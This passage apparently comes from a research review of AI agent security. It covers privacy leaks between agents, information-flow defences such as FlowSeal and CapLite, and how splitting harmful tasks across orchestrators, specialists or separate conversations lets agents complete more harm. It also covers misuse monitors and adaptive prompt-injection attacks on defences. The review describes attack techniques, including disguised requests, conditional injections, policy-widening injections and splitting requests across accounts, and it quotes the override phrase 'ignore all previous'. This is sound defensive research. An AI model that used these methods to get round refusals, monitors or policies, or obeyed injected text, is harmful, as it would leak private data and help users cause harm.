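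These figures can also include leaks that no outsider saw. If a coordinator agent sends a whole medical record to a worker agent in the same hospital, the benchmark counts a leak even if nobody else reads it. El Yagoubi and colleagues defend this strict standard because some privacy laws limit unnecessary sharing inside an organisation, and because each extra copy gives an attacker another place to find the data.

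Filtering only the final answer leaves copies of private information inside the system. In one set of scenarios without attacks, an output filter reduced leaks in the answer from 48% to 1%, but leaks inside the system stayed at 31%. A prompt about privacy reduced leaks to 19% in the answer and 29% inside the system.

Ogundoyin and Ikram took 485 of these scenarios and varied the number and arrangement of the agents. The share of scenarios with at least one improper disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but the recipients changed. At least one agent outside the original pair received a protected value in 34% to 39% of scenarios in a system of seven agents around one coordinator, and in 50% to 52% in a hierarchy of seven agents. These tests used only one model, Qwen3-32B. Ogundoyin and Ikram also found that the choice of agent framework could matter far more than the arrangement.

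### Rules in the prompt and checks in code

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that a prompt cannot reliably protect private data from someone who is talking to the agent. In one of their scenarios, Jane's agent knows Mark's psychiatric diagnosis and Mark's ex-wife wants to learn it. In an earlier defence, which other researchers had found by automated search, the prompt requires the agent to check who sent each request for information, ask Mark for consent and wait for his reply.

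The procedure worked well against the attacks it was developed for, but it starts only if the model recognises a request for information. Shim and colleagues designed three attacks that don't look like requests. The first presents the disclosure as a contribution to a shared document. The second has the agent correct a list of true and false statements, which reveals that the statements it leaves unchanged are true. The third makes the request in one channel and has the agent disclose the data in another.

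Their own defence, FlowSeal, works like this:

1. Before the task starts, the system registers each sensitive record with its owner and permitted recipients. It can take these from existing information, such as a document's access list.
2. When a tool returns data, software records which sensitive records the agent has read. Text derived from several records needs permission for all of them.
3. When the agent tries to write or share something, software identifies the recipient. It lets messages to trusted recipients through and blocks those to banned ones.
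4. If the recipient is unknown and lacks permission for some of the records, a separate model compares those records with the proposed text and answers only "safe" or "blocked".

The agent can ask the owner for consent, but it can't skip the check. Shim and colleagues tested both defences on 105 scenarios, with three runs of each. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the agent and another model judged the results. The table gives the share of sensitive items that leaked.

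| Attack | Procedure in the prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Faked consent (an earlier attack) | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Correcting a list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal also completed more harmless tasks, 72.4% compared with 44.7%. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the list attack leaked 34.7% of the items past PrivacyChecker, whose verdict the agent could ignore, and none past FlowSeal. That test counted only facts the agent wrote out word for word.

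The researchers prove that protected data can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model makes a mistake. Code guarantees that the check happens, but the model decides the result. When the researchers replaced the model with a rule that let everything through, the shared-document attack leaked 24.9% of the items. With a rule that blocked everything, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. The checking model's main advantage over the agent is that it never sees the attacker's conversation, although an attacker may influence the text it checks.

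Shim and colleagues compared FlowSeal with five defences, all of which relied on a language model's judgement. They left out FIDES, the label system by Costa and colleagues, and claim that its policies depend on the language model, although software checks the labels in Costa and colleagues' design. The results are therefore good evidence that enforcing rules in code works better than relying on prompts, but they don't show that FlowSeal is better than other systems that use labels. Shim and colleagues also excluded prompt injection from their tests.

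### What still gets past a filter on every message

El Yagoubi and colleagues found that 82% of the leaks they detected were paraphrases, such as "being treated for diabetes" in place of a diagnostic code. A program that searches for codes and account numbers would miss these. Language models catch more of them, but paraphrase was still the main way data got past FlowSeal's checker.

An agent can also reveal a private commitment by explaining a decision. Suppose someone asks the Project X agent to move the client demonstration to Thursday, and it replies that the team has promised Thursday to another client. That client's identity or existence may be secret, even if no record marks it as secret. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that 1.8% of messages justifying a decision disclosed the protected value, compared with 25.9% of messages in which someone asked the agent to confirm something, so requests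 for confirmation seem much riskier than requests for reasons. They tracked one chosen value per scenario, so they would have missed most commitments like the one to Thursday's client.

Refusals can be informative too. Suppose a stranger thinks there's a 10% chance that the engineer is ill, and asks. The agent always declines to answer if the engineer is ill, and declines 20% of the time otherwise. After a refusal, the stranger should put the chance at

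0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%.

To keep its refusals from revealing anything, the agent would have to refuse equally often whether the answer is sensitive or harmless, so it would refuse some harmless questions. Correcting a list leaks information in a similar way, because which items the agent leaves unchanged depends on the secret. FlowSeal's checker doesn't give reasons when it blocks a message, since the reasons could also leak information.

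Messages that are harmless separately can also reveal private information when combined. If one agent reports that four people on Project X earn 240,000 in total and another reports that three of them earn 180,000, anyone who reads both can work out the fourth salary. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes this problem in chains of agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram report that in earlier work by Patil and colleagues, asking the model to reason step by step blocked only 31% to 39% of such reconstructions.

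Their own results were more reassuring. They examined about 179,000 single messages and combinations of messages or agents in which no part disclosed the protected value, and could not confirm any case where the value could be reconstructed. Agents did disclose more values directly as conversations got longer, but 62% of first disclosures came between the first and third turns. However, the scenarios weren't designed so that separate pieces would together reveal a value, and they don't claim that the risk is absent elsewhere. Shim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an attacker could get a fact past FlowSeal by splitting it across several writes. According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of agent privacy, information-flow control is the only protection it reviewed that addresses both this kind of combination and inference over a session.

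Long conversations may also change how an agent behaves. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents become more likely to treat sensitive facts as shareable after seeing other agents disclose them. Limiting which messages an agent sees might reduce this effect, even when the hidden messages contain nothing the agent shouldn't know.

Saved sessions create a different problem because they can mix material meant for different audiences. A user might discuss the engineer's surgery with an agent and later return to the same session to write a client update. One strict label for the whole session would block the update, but ignoring labels could let the update mention the surgery. It's better to store each item with its own permitted readers and build a new view for each task. The view for the client update would leave out the surgery and anything the model wrote after reading about it. Gupta and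 colleagues cleared the memory after each task, so they didn't measure this risk, but they cite earlier work in which leaks increased as tasks accumulated.

### How much should agents withhold?

Agents that share nothing sensitive often can't do their work. When El Yagoubi and colleagues banned all sharing of sensitive data between agents in 50 scenarios, the agents completed only 35% to 65% of the tasks. A filter that removed only the fields a channel wasn't allowed to carry reduced leaks inside the system from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

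Ogundoyin and Ikram compared a filter that removes every sensitive value it detects with one that first checks whether the recipient may have it. In their comparison, checking the recipient preserved far more proper disclosures with little increase in improper ones. Improper disclosures fell from 96.7% with no filter to about 28% with the first filter and about 29% with the second, but the first let through only 20.5% of proper disclosures, compared with 94.1% for the second. Both filters missed values mainly because the detector failed to find them, which accounted for 95.5% of the improper disclosures that remained.

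Asking the owner for consent is another way to let proper disclosures through, but a cautious agent may not ask. In a test by Shim and colleagues, someone made a legitimate request for private records, and the owner would agree if asked. FlowSeal released the records 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for the prompt-based defences. Its 72.4% score on harmless tasks doesn't reflect this low rate, because those tasks needed no private data.

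When agents belong to different organisations, it's harder to correct a mistake after a message has been sent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that an organisation can control a whole system on its own only if it governs every agent in it. Within one company, as in the Project X case, the mail agent could report a two-week delay without mentioning the surgery, and the manager could ask the engineer directly if the reason mattered.

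## Can hiding context make harmful requests harder to refuse?

The defences described so far mostly assume that the user is trustworthy. If the user wants to do harm, limiting what each model sees can make an agent less safe, because a model has to recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it. Suppose the user asks the agent to trick a colleague into revealing confidential details of Project X. A model that reads the whole request may well refuse. If several models share the work, one might be told only to fill in an address, another to enter some text and another to click a button, and none of these instructions looks suspicious by itself.

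### The same harmful tasks in 13 systems

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave the same harmful tasks to a single agent and to 12 arrangements of several agents. The tasks came from benchmarks for three environments: a web browser, a desktop computer and a programming environment. The researchers tested GPT-4o in all three and each of five other models in at least one.

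In each run, the system refused while planning, refused after handing out the work, took some harmful actions without finishing the task, or completed the task. The prompts contained no safety instructions, so any refusal came from the model's training.

In one arrangement, an orchestrator receives the user's request and directs four specialists, each limited to one kind of browser action, such as clicking or filling in a form. Every order starts a new context that contains only the specialist's instructions, the tools it may use and that order. The specialist doesn't see the user's request unless the orchestrator copies it into the order.

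The table shows GPT-4o's results on 100 harmful browser tasks. The last column gives its utility on 42 ordinary ones.

| Arrangement | Refused while planning | Refused during execution | Partial harm | Completed harm | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75% | 1% | 14% | 10% | 92.9% |
| Orchestrator with one executor | 94% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 83.3% |
| Orchestrator with four specialists | 45% | 2% | 22% | 31% | 97.6% |
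| Four specialists in a chain | 53% | 6% | 25% | 16% | 95.2% |
| Four peers who see the goal | 78% | 4% | 11% | 7% | 81.0% |

Completed harm tripled when an orchestrator directed four specialists, an increase too large to attribute to chance. Utility also rose slightly, so a developer who tested only ordinary tasks would not have noticed the problem.

The four peers have no orchestrator and can pass work to each other freely. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the peers refused more often than the specialists because each peer could see the user's goal. But removing the orchestrator also changes who plans the work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the goal. The peers' 7% is also too close to the single agent's 10% to show that the peers were safer.

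The ranking changed when GPT-4o had to write malicious programs. A single agent completed 9.4% of these tasks, compared with 17.5% for an orchestrator with four specialists, 20.6% for four peers, and 42.5% for a chain of four agents. The chain passed the work from design to coding, review and testing, as an ordinary engineering team might. Hagag and colleagues think this made harmful requests look like legitimate specifications to the later agents.

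The specialists also refused more often in the programming environment, presumably because part of a malicious program is more likely to look malicious than a single mouse click. The orchestrator let through about 74% of the harmful tasks there, and the specialists then refused more than two fifths of those.

### Models with stronger safety training

The increase in completed harm was much smaller for some models. The following figures are for the browser tasks.

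| Model | One agent | Orchestrator with four specialists | Four peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 31% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 37% | 20% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 35% | 36% |

In every arrangement, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%. GPT-5.4 also completed almost none of the harmful programming tasks. Good safety training can therefore largely make up for missing context, at least on these tasks. With Qwen3-VL and Llama 70B, the four peers, which all saw the goal, completed more harmful tasks than a single agent, so sharing the goal isn't reliably safe either.

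Counting only completed harmful tasks somewhat understates GPT-5.4's harmful behavior. When an orchestrator wrote a detailed plan for a single executor, GPT-5.4 completed only 3% of the browser tasks, but it took some harmful actions without finishing the task in another 25%, compared with 3% when it worked alone.

The desktop results are less informative because there were only 44 harmful tasks. GPT-5.4 completed five of them alone and seven with a single executor. GPT-4o completed two alone and at most eight in any arrangement. But it also completed only one of the 50 ordinary desktop tasks alone and none in the other arrangements, so it may have failed some of the harmful tasks because it was unable to do them rather than because it refused.

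### The orchestrator sees the whole request

Missing context can't fully explain the browser results, because the orchestrator reads the user's request in both setups. The GPT-4o orchestrator refused 94% of the harmful tasks when it had one executor and 45% when it had four specialists. Hagag and colleagues describe a gap in responsibility, where the orchestrator divides the task without judging it and the specialists see too little of the task to judge it.

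An orchestrator that sent a single executor one action at a time still refused 82% of the tasks, so having to give orders in small steps doesn't seem to explain the behaviour of the orchestrator with several specialists. The instruction to choose among them may have made it treat the request as a scheduling problem, though the experiment can't confirm this.

In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that an orchestrator refused more harmful tasks when it had to delegate them in larger steps. Their benchmark has 300 computer tasks in which the user's request is innocent, but carrying it out causes harm because of what the agent finds or produces along the way. In a test on 80 of these tasks, a GPT-5 orchestrator refused five when each order covered at most two steps, and 15 when it had to describe the whole task in one order. Ding and colleagues think that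 writing out the full plan made the danger easier to see. The model that carried out the orders, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, refused only one or two tasks at any step size.

They also tested what happens to the user's purpose when an orchestrator rewrites the request. They chose 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had consistently refused when working alone but that the two-model system had consistently attempted. They then gave Claude, again working alone, either the original request or the orchestrator's complete list of orders. Claude did harm in 27.9% of the tasks when given the original request and in 79.1% when given the list.

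Claude saw all the orders together, so hidden steps can't explain this result. The list apparently no longer conveyed the user's goal. When Claude first tried to reconstruct the request from the list and then acted on its reconstruction, the figure was 86.1%. The 43 tasks were chosen because the two systems had behaved differently on them, so the gap is larger than it would be on average. Across all 300 tasks, Claude did harm in 73.0% when it worked alone, 92.7% with GPT-5 as orchestrator, and about 91% when Claude filled both roles.

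A simple remedy would be to send the user's original words to every model along with its order. This wouldn't weaken the protection against injection, because a legitimate user's request contains none of the attacker's text unless the user has pasted some in. In the Project X table, for example, the mail reader could receive the user's request without exposing the planner to the emails. But the request may contain private information the mail reader doesn't need. None of the 13 systems was tested with this remedy while the orchestrator was still in place.

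### Does sharing more of the record help?

Hagag and colleagues tested something close to it by keeping the arrangement fixed and changing how much each agent could see of the others' work. With private memory, an agent saw only its own state. With shared memory, every agent saw all the others' actions and reasoning. In an intermediate condition, each agent saw only its own earlier reasoning.

The table gives GPT-4o's rates of completed harm, with the change in the number of tasks.

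| Environment and arrangement | Private memory | Shared memory | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, orchestrator with specialists | 31.0% | 33.0% | 2 more of 100 |
| Browser, peers | 7.0% | 8.0% | 1 more of 100 |
| Programming, orchestrator with specialists | 17.5% | 23.8% | 10 more of 160 |
| Programming, peers | 20.6% | 15.0% | 9 fewer of 160 |
| Desktop, orchestrator with specialists | 9.1% | 9.1% | None of 44 |
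| Desktop, peers | 13.6% | 18.2% | 2 more of 44 |

Hagag and colleagues count one of the six combinations as improving with more sharing, two as worsening and three as showing no consistent effect. They call the desktop peers the clearest negative case because harm rose at each step, but the total rise was only two tasks. Even the larger changes of nine and ten tasks could be due to chance, and Hagag and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

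Scoring errors add to the uncertainty. After correcting the mistakes they had found, the researchers checked a tenth of the remaining logs and disagreed with 7% of the scores. They corrected these too, but the unchecked logs probably contain similar errors. The safest conclusion is that sharing the record had no effect large enough for this experiment to detect. In the browser, the orchestrator already had the request and refused about as often with shared memory as without it.

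### Judging the request before dividing it

A system can hide untrusted data from a model while still showing it the user's purpose. CaMeL's privileged model, like the Project X planner, reads the user's full request but none of the emails, so it could refuse a harmful request before dividing the work.

Designers have mostly used such components for a different purpose. In *PlanGuard* (2026), an isolated planner reads only the user's instruction and the tool definitions, and lists the actions the task needs. The system compares the agent's actions with this list. If the user asked for something harmful, the list would contain harmful actions unless the planner refused to write it.

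*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes screening the user's first message, which CaMeL trusts. The screen looks for suspicious web addresses, phrases such as "ignore all previous", and statistically unusual text. It might catch an attack that the user pasted in by accident, but a plainly worded request for help with fraud would probably pass.

Hagag and colleagues tested no dedicated safeguards, so there is little direct evidence on how well a separate model that only judges requests would work. Their orchestrator with one executor refused more often than a single agent in the browser, which is encouraging, but in the programming environment the same arrangement lowered refusals during planning from 84.4% to 53.1%. A model that only judges requests might be more consistent than one that also has to plan the work.

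Such a judge would have to be better than the guard models tested in *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which are small models that classify text as safe or unsafe. They flagged fewer than 5% of harmful tasks from the first step alone, and at most 27% even when they could read all the steps together. The benchmark disguises harmful goals as routine technical work. The largest guard had only about eight billion parameters, so a stronger model might do much better.

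A judge that sees only the request cannot catch harm that comes from the data. In one case described by Ding and colleagues, a user innocently asks the agent to forward a document that turns out to contain confidential credentials. A confidentiality label could stop the agent from sending it outside. Labels help less with a phishing page that asks for the user's own password, unless a policy restricts which sites may receive passwords.

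### Checking actions as well as requests

The system can also check each action against the original request. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a guard that does this before every tool call. The guard receives the request, up to 20 earlier steps and the proposed call with its arguments, but not the agent's reasoning or the text of any skills (stored instructions for particular kinds of task) that the agent has retrieved. A call doesn't run if the guard blocks it or fails to answer in time. Unlike the browser specialists, this guard receives both the purpose and the action. An attacker could still reach it if the earlier steps included untrusted tool results.

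*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 simulated transcripts. In some, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests within one conversation. In others, a tool result contains an injection. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.95 on the split requests, meaning they would score a random harmful transcript higher than a random harmless one 95% of the time. Their AUC on the injections was 0.99. Monitors that instead judged the content of the conversation had an AUC of 0.52 on injections, barely better than guessing.

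Recognising a harmful transcript is easier than stopping the harm in time. Pramod and colleagues counted a warning as timely only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that achieved the goal. By this measure, every monitor did poorly on split requests. A warning is too late if the agent has already sent a harmful email, but warning at the first innocent request would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

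A monitor that reads the whole conversation is exposed to the attacker's text, but if it can only block actions, an injection could at most make it miss an attack or block useful work. The monitor would still collect private data from every agent, which is why Yang and colleagues warn that wider oversight requires more trust and weakens privacy. Pramod and colleagues cite research in which monitors often performed better when shown less, so the monitor may not need to see everything.

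### When the user divides the task

The user can also split a harmful task across separate conversations, so that no component receives the whole request. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested seven agents, including ones using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Six of the agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of whole harmful tasks, but only 5.5% to 16.6% after the tasks had been split. Anthropic reported that real attackers used Claude Code for cyber espionage by giving it small, innocent-looking tasks without the full context. According to Fortune (2025), they tried to infiltrate about 30 organisations.

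Changing what each model sees within one conversation can't solve this. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers defences that record each user's requests and check for signs of misuse across them. The provider would have to store more of every user's history, and an attacker could try to evade detection by spreading the requests over several accounts.

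## How well does separation hold against informed attackers, and what does it cost?

AgentDojo's standard attack texts date from 2024, so they are older than most of the defences researchers now test on them. A low attack success rate shows only that a defence stops those texts. A real attacker who learns which defence an agent uses can set up a copy of it and keep rewriting an email until it works.

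### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Attack success rose above 90% for most of the 12, although most had originally reported rates near zero. In one method, a language model repeatedly rewrote the attack text based on the target's responses.

All 12 defences applied to the model or the text it read. Some trained the model to ignore injected instructions, some marked the untrusted text or repeated the user's request after it, and others used a detector. None removed the ability to act from the model that read the attacker's text.

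*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of defence against an attacker with much less information. This attacker doesn't know which defence the agent uses and learns only how many user tasks each injection hijacked. A language model takes a ranked list of earlier attempts, generates possible reasons they worked or failed, and writes a new one. The model gets six rounds for each of the attacker's goals. The table gives attack success against GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

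| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier filters tool results | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | A classifier filters tool results | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | A language model removes injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Software checks calls against a plan, and a model looks for conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard blocked the fixed attack every time but let through more than a quarter of the adapted attacks. Defences that restrict actions held up better. CaMeL, the plan-first system, was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it lost the most utility on four of the five models. It checks where a value came from, so rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker as long as the policies are right.

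How often attacks succeeded also depended on the user's request. If the request is open-ended, such as doing everything on an online to-do list, the attacker can write an injection that looks like one more item. On tasks like this, 46–54% of the adapted attacks got past the three filters. DRIFT and Progent, another system that restricts tool calls, let through at most 11% on every type of task. But on many of the open-ended tasks they permitted only tools that read data, so the agent presumably couldn't do what the user wanted either.

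### A first adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that systems such as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent have not yet undergone the kind of test that broke earlier defences. An attack on these systems has to reach its goal through actions that the policy already allows, or corrupt whatever decides what the policy allows, because fooling a detector is not enough.

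One proposed test uses an attacker who knows the policy and can try several approaches, including optimising the attack's wording, faking the source of a piece of data, persuading the user to approve a bad action, and leaking data through side effects such as errors. Its targets include Progent and CaMeL, but so far it has been run only on Progent, with one hand-written attack.

In Progent, a language model reads the user's request and writes a policy specifying which tool calls the agent may make. Ordinary software then checks every call against the policy. The model can also widen the policy after seeing tool results, which an attacker can exploit. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an injection that describes the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, hoping the model would change the policy to allow it.

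| AgentDojo suite | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

On average, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one. The researchers think its gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey, which outweighed any effect on the policy. The adaptive attack succeeded slightly more often in banking, but the percentages imply only eight successes in 216 attempts instead of four. The workspace results don't measure Progent's protection, because the agent resisted those attacks without it.

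The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and the test used eight user tasks from each suite. Narisetty and colleagues say the result is consistent with enforced policies being harder to beat than detectors, but doesn't establish it. They didn't optimise the attack automatically or try one that used only permitted actions. Optimising an attack can make it more effective, and against Twin Agent it raised the success rate from zero to 4.7%.

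### Small models that write their own rules

The quality of Progent's policy depends on the model that writes it. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) examined this problem by comparing four existing systems on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. In each system, the agent's own model writes something that software then enforces: a program in CaMeL, a policy in Progent, a graph of the planned tool calls in IPIGuard, and a sequence of calls with a checklist for their arguments in DRIFT.

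The paper's own system, CapLite, leaves these decisions to fixed rules. Software classifies each tool as a read or write tool based on its name and description. A planning model that sees only the user's request then commits to every write before the agent reads any data. When the agent tries to write, software checks that each recipient, amount, account and web address exactly matches a value in the user's request.

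The table gives averages over the 15 models. Tokens are the fragments of text a model processes, and providers usually charge by the token.

| System | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Successful attacks in 13,935 | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28.0k |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63.4k |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60.5k |
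| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28.1k |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93.7k |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17.1k |

CaMeL and CapLite were much safer than the other systems but completed fewer tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of mistake each system allows. If a model writes a policy that is too broad, an attack gets through, whereas a faulty program usually fails to run, so the user's task fails. CaMeL ended up without a working program in up to 68% of episodes, depending on the model, and its repeated attempts to repair programs used many tokens.

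Some low attack counts also came from agents that completed few tasks. DRIFT had no successful attacks on four models, but those models completed fewer than 10% of their tasks. 17 of CaMeL's 20 failures came from a single model, so CaMeL's average is a poor estimate of how often a typical model would fail.

CapLite's result of zero successful attacks comes mostly from tests with AgentDojo's standard attack. Xu and colleagues also tried two attacks designed against CapLite. One told the agent to open the attacker's web address with a read-only tool, and the other planted a record that matched something the user had described. CapLite stopped all 168 attempts of the first type and all 104 of the second, while about half of each succeeded against the undefended agent. Xu and colleagues didn't search for more effective wordings, but wording should matter less here because CapLite's final check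 compares values rather than interpreting text.

Further tests on eight of the models showed that CapLite needs both of its main restrictions. Without the final check, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When the check remained but the planner could add writes after reading the data, 53 succeeded. In those cases, the attacker's goal needed only values the user had mentioned.

CaMeL might not do as badly with a stronger model. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens.

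### Attacks that the benchmarks leave out

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) varies the type of attack instead of adapting it to a defence. It describes injections by nine properties, such as whether the user can see the text and whether it takes effect only under some condition. Most attacks in existing benchmarks are visible, unconditional and contained in a single text. In the nine benchmarks the paper examines, 13% of the possible pairs of properties never occur together.

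One test paired each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's workspace suite with one attack. A language model then rewrote each case so that the injection depended on a condition, stayed on the user's topic, and changed only the content of the agent's actions or answer. For example, such an injection might tell an agent summarising an invoice to report a total of $50 instead of $500.

The agent used GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model. None of the 40 original attacks succeeded, even with no defence. The rewritten attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases with no defence, 7.5% with PromptArmor (which uses a language model to find and remove injections) and 2.5% with CaMeL. During these attacks, the agent completed 27.5% of the user's tasks with CaMeL, compared with 90% with PromptArmor.

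The detector MELON did no better than no defence, with an attack success rate of 20%. It reruns the task with the user's request hidden and looks for actions that the agent still takes. An injection that takes effect only when the user makes a particular request may stay inactive in the rerun and so go undetected.

With 40 cases, rates of 17.5%, 7.5% and 2.5% mean seven, three and one successful attacks. If CaMeL had no effect, a gap at least as large as seven against one would still occur about 6% of the time, so the result is decent but not conclusive evidence that it helped. The difference between one and three could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that CaMeL was safer than PromptArmor. CaMeL was much less useful in this setting, with 11 completed tasks against 36.

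The attacks didn't target a particular defence, which probably favours PromptArmor. Its filter is a language model that reads the attacker's text, so an attacker who knew about it could try to fool the filter as well as the agent. In CaMeL, an attacker can't fool the planner this way, but the quarantined model can still report the wrong total.

### What zero successful attacks means

Suppose each attack has the same probability p of succeeding, and n independent attacks all fail. The probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of the usual 95% interval is the value of p at which that probability falls to 2.5%:

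p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n) ≈ 3.7/n

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 cases for each model and protection on MultiAgentDojo. Zero successful attacks in 949 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. An attacker can send many emails, and at a rate of 0.4%, roughly 175 independent attempts would give an even chance of at least one success.

Benchmark cases are also less independent than this calculation assumes. The current version of AgentDojo combines 97 user tasks with 35 attacker goals to make its 949 cases, so a defence that handles one goal well may pass dozens of related cases. CapLite's 13,935 episodes repeat nearly the same cases on 15 models, so the real uncertainty is greater than the upper limit of about 0.03% that the formula would give.

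The interval also applies only to attacks like those in the test. For example, *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successes in 140 multi-step attacks on agents using Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but it doesn't conclude that these agents are safe. Published attacks often succeed because of unusual phrasings found by automated training, and the paper's hand-written imitations were probably too close to the attacks that the models had learned to reject.

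Automated attacks can fail because of their own limitations. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, tried an attack program that learns from its successes. In most configurations the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from, and the paper does not count this failure as evidence of robustness. According to *Climbing the Hill* (2026), two such programs fail in the same way against leading models, but OpenAI's internal attacker, GPT-Red, reportedly succeeds.

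### What a proof assumes

A proof can rule out attacks that nobody has tried, which no amount of testing can do. For example, if the planner's input contains nothing derived from an email, no wording of that email can change the plan. But such a proof depends on assumptions that are easy to get wrong.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the conditions for such a guarantee. The policy must match what its author intended, the labels must be right, and every consequential action must pass through the software that checks it, which must itself be free of exploitable errors. An enforced policy may still not match what the user wanted, and the paper treats checking this as an open research problem.

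The labels are a likely weak point because someone has to assign them to real data. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted. If a developer connected a new mailbox to the Project X agent and forgot to label its contents, the planner would treat a stranger's email as trusted. The proof would still be correct, but it would no longer apply to the company's agent.

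CapLite also trusts tool descriptions and uses them to decide which tools can change something. If an attacker supplied a tool that deleted files but had a harmless name, such as "get_report", and a harmless description, CapLite would let the agent use it freely. Xu and colleagues found that the classifications of AgentDojo's 74 tools all matched labels from a language model, but those tools have accurate names.

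A guarantee can also cover less than a reader might expect. CapLite's guarantee covers the recipient and amount of a payment, but not the text of a message or the date of a booking, so an attacker could change the date of a hotel reservation without violating the guarantee.

Even when a programming language provides the guarantee, the developer has to close its loopholes. ELBA uses Haskell, but Zhou and colleagues point out that standard Haskell includes functions that hide a program's effects from its type, so the agent's programs have to use a restricted version without them. The interpreter errors that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL were similar loopholes.

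A proof can rule out whole classes of attack, but only if the system matches its description. Testing the finished system can reveal mismatches, such as a missing label or a faulty interpreter, if some attack happens to exploit them.

### Training the model instead

Separation would be unnecessary if developers could train a model to ignore every injection. The newest models are much harder to attack than earlier ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a large public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Training seems to matter more than general ability. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which describes that competition, reports that models with similar capabilities differed substantially in how often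 they resisted attacks.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker, made up of 16 agents in eight teams that share notes and a ranking of their best attempts. Together, the agents can try up to 320 injections in each of 100 scenarios. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it record health measurements instead. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the model resisted every attempt when Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack.

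| Model under attack | Resisted the first 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

When weaker models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in all or nearly all the scenarios. A tester who used only those attackers might have concluded that the problem was solved.

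These figures probably overstate the danger to a deployed agent. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker harmless goals, so the models' training to refuse harmful actions didn't help. They also switched off Google's defences outside the model, and a real attacker may not get hundreds of attempts with clear feedback. The researchers still conclude that developers shouldn't rely on training alone.

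With separation, the planner in the tutoring example would fix its actions before reading the booking result. It would have no reason to include the health tool, and no wording in the result could add it. Kurakin and colleagues didn't run their attacker against such a design. That test would be useful because a swarm of agents might still find ways to misuse the actions in the plan.

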